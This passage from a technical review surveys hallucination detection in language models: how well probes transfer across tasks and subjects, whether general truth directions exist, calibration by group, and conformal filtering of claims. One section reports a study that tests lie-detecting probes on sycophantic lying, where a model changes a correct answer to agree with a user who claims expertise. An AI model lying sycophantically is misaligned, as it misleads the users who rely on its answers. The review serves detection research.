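This is the same effect that the popularity score showed in the earlier arithmetic, with tasks in place of famous and obscure people. A linear probe could identify the business descriptions perfectly from the model's activations, so any trained detector could easily have used the task as a shortcut.

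When Dubanowska and colleagues moved detectors from RAGTruth to SQuAD, the AUROCs for Llama 2 7B were between 0.48 and 0.55. A logistic probe trained on SQuAD itself reached 0.69, so SQuAD answers contain a signal that a probe can detect. But ReDeEP scored 0.52 on SQuAD in both the in-domain and the transfer results, so its poor score isn't evidence of a failed transfer. SAPLMA was already weak within each RAGTruth task, so its score had little room to fall.

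There may also be a problem with the logistic probe's figures. Many of its AUROCs match its recall to four decimal places, which would happen if the researchers computed AUROC from yes-or-no verdicts and averaged recall over both classes. A threshold that suits RAGTruth could then put nearly every SQuAD answer in one class and produce an AUROC near 0.5, even if the probe's scores ranked the answers reasonably well.

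Another experiment with the same training data had much better results. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, ran finished answers through a separate language model and trained a logistic probe on its activations. They did this with four models, training the probes only on RAGTruth and testing them on HaluEval, another collection of hallucinations. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 on questions, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries.

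Two of their choices in designing the probe may explain part of the difference. They averaged the hidden states over the whole answer, which beat using a single token by at least 0.07 at every layer tested. They also limited the probe's capacity. For their largest model, compressing the activations to 512 dimensions raised AUROC on new RAGTruth answers from 0.80 to 0.89. Without compression, the probe almost memorised its training answers, with a training AUROC above 0.999. A badly overfitted probe will fail on new data of any kind, so "near-random" is too strong as a general description of probe transfer. Still, performance fell to about 0.67 on summaries, a task that RAGTruth includes, so a shared task doesn't guarantee transfer.

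### Do general truth directions exist?

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that a general truth direction can exist even when probes fail to transfer between domains. They propose that some directions separate true from false claims in almost every domain, while others do so in only one or a few. A probe trained on one domain learns a mixture of these, and it fails elsewhere if the mixture contains too little of the general directions.

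They tested this mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, using five types of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They added two kinds of lie. In sycophantic lying, the model changes its answer to a science or mathematics question to agree with a user who claims expertise. In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt tells the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the instruction and counts as the lie.

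| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any domain | The same domain | above 0.95 |
| Definitions | Empirical facts | 0.99 |
| The five types of statement | The two kinds of lie | about 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five types of statement | about 0.28 |
| All domains together | Each domain | close to the best single-domain probe |

The last row is their main evidence for a general direction, because one linear probe worked everywhere even though many probes failed when moved. They then looked for further directions by removing each one they found and training again. Several mutually perpendicular directions worked across all domains. The first was 85% accurate on logical statements and more accurate in the other domains. After removing these general directions, they found others that worked well in one domain but were near chance in the rest.

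They also replaced ordinary cosine similarity with a version that takes account of how the test activations vary:

cos<sub>Σ</sub>(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* × *b*ᵀΣ*b*)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction and how they vary together. In the two-number example, the arithmetic probe (0, 1) and the shared probe (1, 1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.71. On arithmetic questions, only *y* varies, so the two probes rank the answers identically and their adjusted cosine is 1. Across the pairs of domains tested, the adjusted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

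The 98% is less surprising than it looks, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the test domain's own probe ranks statements almost perfectly, another probe's AUROC has to depend largely on how closely its scores match that probe's. The adjusted cosine describes transfer better, but it can't predict transfer to an unlabelled subject, because calculating it requires a probe already trained on that subject.

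### How far this answers the orthogonality result

Ying and colleagues do answer the argument based on angles between probes. A low ordinary cosine is weak evidence that two tasks share no truth direction. The several general directions they report also weaken the test that tried to rebuild one task's probe from the other six. Each of those six probes supplied only one direction, so a direction useful to all seven tasks could lie outside the space they span.

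Ying and colleagues' results don't show that a probe can work on unseen tasks, because their all-domain probe was trained on labels from every domain on which they tested it. The seven-task probe in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* also had training labels from every task on which it was tested, and it too was only slightly worse than specialised probes. Despite their titles, the two papers therefore agree that one direction can serve many tasks if labels are available for all of them. Ying and colleagues also warn that new kinds of deception may escape even a broadly trained detector.

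They also did not repeat the experiment on the original seven datasets, and their material is easier. A large model can probably recognise that "Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes" is false. When a model answers a question wrongly, it often lacks the fact or, as Cheang and colleagues found, produces the error in much the same way as it recalls a fact. A direction that separates true statements from false ones may therefore not separate correct answers from such errors.

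Some transfer between written statements appears to be real. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests how much of this transfer wording alone could explain by training a classifier on the text of the statements, without any activations. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, the text classifier was 49% accurate, which is chance. Published probes on two Llama 2 models had reached 97% on the same transfer, so they must have used something other than wording.

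How well a probe transfers also depends on the layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect on such statements from the fourth layer onwards. On negated versions, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. Ying and colleagues chose a middle layer because it gave good transfer between their types of statement. The seven-dataset study used the last layer and one at 75% depth, so probes from the middle of those models might have transferred better.

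### From trivia to less familiar subjects

PopQA is more relevant to popularity because it asks about many little-known entities. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained probes on TriviaQA alone and tested them on HaluEval questions and PopQA. They suspected that ordinary probes learn shortcuts, such as associating an answer's length with its correctness.

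To block these shortcuts, they added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was right. Half the correct answers and half the wrong ones came with "True", and the rest with "False". Length or style therefore couldn't help the probe, because the same answer appeared equally often with either target. Each cell gives the AUROC of an ordinary probe, then of the balanced one.

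| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.77, 0.76 | 0.65, 0.74 | 0.54, 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75, 0.69 | 0.69, 0.71 | 0.64, 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.62, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.68 | 0.59, 0.57 |

The balanced probe did better than the ordinary one in five of the six transfers, although it did worse on TriviaQA for two of the three models. This would be expected if ordinary probes gain from shortcuts that hold only on their training data. But the two kinds of probe also used activations from different tokens, so balancing may not explain all of the improvement.

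Every balanced probe did worse on PopQA than on HaluEval, but this doesn't show that the probes failed because the subjects were obscure. The researchers trained no probe on PopQA, and even a specialised one might do poorly there. PopQA's names are also often ambiguous, so models more often asked for clarification instead of answering, and the automatic matching labelled those replies as wrong.

Bhandari and colleagues also compressed Gemma's activations from 2,304 dimensions to the 64 that varied most on TriviaQA. The retrained probe kept 85% of its advantage over guessing on TriviaQA and 95% on HaluEval, but only 56% on PopQA. With 16 dimensions, it did no better than chance on PopQA. Information that helps with less familiar subjects may therefore lie in dimensions that vary little on ordinary trivia, though the test covered only one small model.

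### Untrained signals after the same move

A fall in a probe's AUROC changes the ranking of signals only if the other signals fall less. Most of these transfer studies compare probes only with other probes, so they can't show whether this happens. ReDeEP comes close to an untrained score, but it has settings that need tuning. With Llama 3 8B, its AUROC on Dolly, another dataset of answers based on documents, was 0.62 when tuned on Dolly and 0.50 when tuned on RAGTruth. Rathmayr and colleagues also asked their language models directly whether an answer contained unsupported material, but only on RAGTruth.

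Two studies do allow a comparison. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (Srey, Wu and Luu, 2025) introduced IRIS, a probe that needs no human labels. Llama 3.1 8B reasons about whether a statement is true and gives a confidence, and the probe learns to predict that confidence from the model's activations from that reasoning. The researchers trained the probe on one topic and tested it on others. The table compares those results, averaged over the five other training topics, with the accuracy of simply asking the model whether a statement is true.

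| Test topic | IRIS trained on it | IRIS trained on another topic | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| Cities | 94% | 88% | 91% |
| Biomedicine | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| Education | 64% | 64% | 63% |
| Wikipedia text continued by Falcon | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Wikipedia text continued by GPT-J | 70% | 66% | 65% |

On cities, IRIS was more accurate than the direct question when trained on cities, but less accurate when trained on another topic. On animals, it matched the direct question when trained on animals and was five points less accurate when trained on another topic. On the Wikipedia continuations, it was more accurate than the direct question in both cases. Each topic has at most a few hundred test statements, so gaps of two or three points may be noise. Accuracy also depends on the threshold as well as the ranking.

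The same experiment supports the idea that changing the subject lowers accuracy less than changing the kind of text. Moving between animals and cities, or between biomedicine and education, lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average, while moving between the three source datasets lowered it by 3.4 points. The comparison is weak because the subject average comes from only four results, which range from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 6.0. IRIS may also transfer unusually well because it has the model check a statement whatever the topic.

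The most relevant test is in *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which first compared 19 kinds of probe input on seven benchmarks, grouped into short factual questions, yes-or-no verification and multiple choice. Probes on hidden states and attention were among the best when the training and test data matched, but they lost much of that lead on other benchmarks, especially those in a different group. More compressed inputs, such as the ten highest token probabilities, transferred better. In Shelmanov and colleagues' tests, a detector based on hidden states kept as much of its score as any other, but those tests changed only the subject domain.

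They then trained probes on about 7,000 answers pooled from the benchmarks and applied them, without further training, to single claims from long answers. They also computed token-probability scores and two consistency signals, which used five samples each, for the same claims. The claims covered 500 entities, including people, artworks, books, cities, inventions and films. Moving the probes this way changes the task, the subject, the answer length and the unit being scored at once.

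No type of signal was consistently best. For Qwen3 8B, probes on the more compressed inputs were among the best signals on average. For Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, the untrained signals were often as good or better. The ranking also varied between subjects, and a probe that transferred well to one could perform close to random guessing on another. Each subject had only about 500 to 1,000 claims. With 750 claims, a quarter of them false, an AUROC of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.02, so some changes in the ranking could be due to chance.

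Unlike the detectors trained on biographies, probes trained on short benchmark answers do not reliably outperform untrained signals on long answers. Their practical advantage is that they need only the original answer, while the consistency signals in this test needed five additional answers.

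## Recalibrating scores for each group or subject

A score that does badly on a new subject can sometimes be corrected without retraining. If it is too high by the same amount for every claim about obscure people, subtracting a constant for that group will fix it. Subtracting a constant won't help if the score ranks false claims about these people above true ones. Researchers can estimate how much of the error comes from a constant offset by adding each claim's group as an input to the score and measuring how much it improves.

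### Calibration within overlapping groups

Liu and Wu ran this test on biographies of 8,541 people drawn from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B wrote the biographies, and Llama 2 checked the claims against Wikipedia. The researchers grouped people by nationality, sex or gender, whether they played professional sport, whether they had an entry in the film database IMDb, and how many properties Wikidata recorded for them. They used the number of properties, with cut-offs at 25, 50 and 100, as a proxy for how well documented a person is. Single attributes and pairs of attributes gave 77 groups, so each person belongs to several.

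The overlap makes correction harder, because changing the scores for women also changes them for little-documented women. One of the methods they tested handles this by making one correction at a time:

1. Round every score to one of five levels.
2. For each combination of group and score level, compare the score with the share of labelled claims that are true.
3. Find the combination with the largest squared gap, weighted by its number of claims, and shift its scores to close the gap.
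4. Measure all the gaps again and repeat until the corrections stop helping.

Another method fits all the corrections at once with a logistic regression:

log-odds that a claim is true = *a* + *b* × score + offsets for the claim's groups

Without the offsets, this is Platt scaling, a standard way to calibrate a score. If Platt scaling gives a claim an 80% chance of being true, an offset of −1 for little-documented people lowers that to about 60%.

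Liu and Wu report squared calibration errors. The table gives the square roots of these errors for Llama 2, and these show the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. The last two columns show the group with the largest error.

| Signal | Everyone, uncorrected | Everyone, Platt scaling | Worst group, Platt scaling | Worst group, with offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency over four extra samples | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
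| P(True) | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

Platt scaling almost removed the error for the whole dataset but left a gap of about 25 points in the worst group. Adding group offsets cut that gap by about two thirds for all three signals, and results for Mistral were similar. The step-by-step method also roughly halved the worst error for each signal, compared with its version without groups.

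The worst group for consistency was people from Europe or the Middle East with fewer than 25 Wikidata properties. For both models, the five groups that gained most from the correction all had fewer than 25 properties. But sparse documentation can't be the whole explanation, because with Llama the typical gap after Platt scaling was 0.16 for little-documented people who were not professional athletes and 0.05 for little-documented professional athletes.

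A large part of the calibration error for little-documented people is therefore an offset. The published errors are squared, so they don't show whether confidence was too high or too low. Some of the offset could come from true claims wrongly marked false. Correcting for that part would wrongly lower the scores of true claims about these people.

Group corrections also need many labels. When Liu and Wu repeated the test on 683 people from FActScore, the offsets reduced Llama's worst-group gap for consistency only from 0.22 to 0.19. They suspect the smaller dataset is the reason. The correction worked least well on FActScore, though it might matter most there because the dataset includes many very obscure people.

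### Calibration improves, but the order within a biography stays the same

All claims in one biography belong to the same groups, so they all get the same offset. In the earlier example, the false claim that Marta Hollesen studied painting scored 0.6, and the true claim about her birth year scored 0.3. Any correction that preserves the order of the scores will keep the false claim ahead. It might change the scores to 0.4 and 0.2, which could be better calibrated, but the AUROC for her biography would still be 0.67.

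The step-by-step method can be an exception because it shifts each score level separately, so one level could move past another. That could change AUROC within a group, but two claims with the same score and the same groups would still be tied.

A group correction can also raise pooled AUROC without improving how claims are ranked within any group. In the 200-claim example with a constant confidence of 0.9, lowering the confidence to 0.4 for obscure people removes the calibration error and raises pooled AUROC from 0.5 to 0.77, but AUROC within each group stays at 0.5.

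A Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a remainder that shrinks as the scores being evaluated better separate true from false claims. For Llama's uncorrected consistency scores, the total is 0.475, of which 0.323 is calibration error and 0.152 is the remainder. Platt scaling lowered the total to 0.152 by removing nearly all of the calibration error, and it left the remainder unchanged.

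| Signal | Brier score, Platt scaling | Brier score, with group offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.152 | 0.143 |
| P(True) | 0.157 | 0.149 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.161 | 0.150 |

Before correction, the three signals had very different calibration errors. Correction with enough labelled claims almost removes those differences, so the choice between signals then depends on how well each one separates true from false claims. Consistency still separated them best, but the group offsets improved the rating slightly more than they improved the other two signals. This is possibly because consistency already falls for obscure people, so knowing the group adds less to it.

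### Filtering claims to a guaranteed error rate

Instead of showing a confidence for each claim, a system can delete the doubtful ones. Conformal filtering chooses the cut-off so that a set share of answers, such as 90%, should contain no false claims after filtering:

1. For each labelled answer, find the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim. For Hollesen, this is just above 0.6, which also removes her correct birth year.
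2. Sort the cut-offs for all *n* labelled answers and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the accepted error rate. With 99 answers and α = 0.10, this is the 90th.
3. Delete every claim in new answers that scores below that cut-off.

The guarantee holds only on average over the population that the labelled answers came from, so the error rate for obscure people can be far above the limit. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are about famous people and 20 are about obscure people:

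| Subject | Answers | Still contain an error, one cut-off of 0.7 | Still contain an error, separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous people | 80 | 4 (5%) | 8 (10%), cut-off 0.6 |
| Obscure people | 20 | 6 (30%) | 2 (10%), cut-off 0.9 |
| All | 100 | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) |

The single cut-off meets the 10% limit overall, but errors remain in 30% of the answers about obscure people. If half of all prompts were about obscure people, the overall rate would rise to 17.5%, even if the rate within each group stayed the same. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) addresses cases like this, where the mix of domains changes in an unknown way.

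Separate cut-offs fix the problem, but they delete more claims about obscure people and need labelled answers from every group. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that small groups get stricter cut-offs and keep fewer claims. With a 90% target and nine labelled answers, the rule has to use the strictest of the nine cut-offs. With eight or fewer, no cut-off is strict enough, and the filter deletes every claim.

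Noh and colleagues try to keep more claims by changing how the filter uses the scores. They add claims, starting with the most likely, while the product of their probabilities stays above a cut-off. Three claims with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 have a product of 0.85, which is the chance that all three are true if their errors are independent. They report that this method, with scores combined from several language models, met its targets and kept substantially more claims than earlier filters.

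### Guarantees by popularity and by medical question set

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) explains that no method can guarantee the error rate for every individual prompt without further assumptions. Researchers therefore have to choose which groups or features the guarantee should cover.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, adjusted the cut-off for popularity. They had GPT-3.5 write 8,516 biographies and let the cut-off vary smoothly with the number of views of the person's Wikipedia page. The error rate varied with popularity under a single cut-off but stayed close to the target at every level under the adjusted one. The adjusted cut-off kept more claims about people with many page views and fewer about people with few. Only 1.5% of the people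 had fewer than 100 views in the month measured, so the test provides little evidence about the most obscure people.

The guarantee was also weak, because the available scores did a poor job of separating true from false biography claims. Cherian and colleagues therefore allowed up to three false claims in each filtered answer. If they allowed none while trying to keep most of the text, the method could rarely guarantee more than a 50% chance of success.

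Liu and Wu required every remaining claim to be true and measured how far each group's error rate was from a 10% target. One of their methods predicts a cut-off from all the scores in an answer. For people with fewer than 25 Wikidata properties, it missed the target by 5.6 points with Llama and 6.6 with Mistral. Adding group information reduced those misses to 1.7 and 1.2 points and changed the overall number of facts kept only a little. On the 683 FActScore people, group information gave no clear improvement.

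Cherian and colleagues used four collections of health questions, including common health searches and questions about medication. Their method aimed to control the error rate within each collection and also accounted for features such as question length. At a 90% target, a consistency score kept 24% of claims on average, while a learned combination of four scores kept 39%.

They also tried keeping at least 70% of the claims in most answers and reporting a different guarantee for each answer. These guarantees ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed rates well. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting almost the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee allowed nearly all of it to stay.

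A patient may find it hard to use an answer with a 63% chance of having no errors, but the 90% version gives almost no information. The groups are also broad, so a guarantee that holds across a collection of medication questions can still fail for rarely prescribed drugs, for the same reason that the average guarantee failed for obscure people. GPT-3.5 labeled each claim by whether a reference answer supported it, so a correct detail missing from the reference could count as an error.

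### Changing the subject after calibration

The subject-transfer problem also affects conformal filters. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) set one cut-off for Mistral's answers about both inventions and landmarks. It met the target on average, but too many answers about landmarks still contained errors, and the filter was stricter than necessary for inventions.

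Accuracy alone probably doesn't explain this. In Shelmanov and colleagues' tests, Mistral made fewer errors about landmarks than about inventions, but claim-conditioned probability, the score Rubashevskii and colleagues used for filtering, was much worse at detecting the landmark errors. Filtering can therefore miss the target even on a subject with more accurate answers if the false claims get high scores.

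Rubashevskii and colleagues predict a suitable cut-off from the meaning of the prompt and divide the claims' uncertainty scores by it. This brought both subjects closer to the target. However, dividing every score in an answer by the same number doesn't change the order of its claims. The method also used labelled answers from both subjects.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, assume that only unlabelled questions are available for the new subject. They train a classifier to distinguish the old subject's questions from the new subject's, then give more weight to old questions that resemble new ones. If the two sets are the same size, an old question with a predicted 80% probability of being new gets a weight of 4, while one with a 20% probability gets 0.25.

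They tested this on multiple-choice questions, where the method returns a set of answers that should include the right one 90% of the time. They used 16 models and all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on the other. Without the weights, every model's coverage was well below 90% on some pairs, and several models' coverage was below 90% on more than half of them. Weighting raised the median coverage for every model but made the answer sets somewhat larger. Weighting works best when similar questions have similar score distributions, which may not be true of prompts about a famous and an obscure chemist that differ only in the name.

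In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calibrated filters on claims written by GPT-4, then applied them to other models' biographies, search answers and mathematics solutions. All the models had reference text to work from. The share of answers without errors could fall below the target, especially at strict settings, and the drop was largest in mathematics. Even when the task stays the same, changing a model's sampling temperature or numerical precision can undermine the guarantee, according to *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026).

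Some of the scores that Chen and colleagues tested stayed on target after the data changed, but filters using them kept few true claims. An empty answer counts as having no errors, so a filter can meet any target by deleting everything. In another test, the researchers replaced a quarter of the true claims in biographies with plausible false ones, and the filter missed its target. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration data brought it back on target but left far more of the filtered answers empty.
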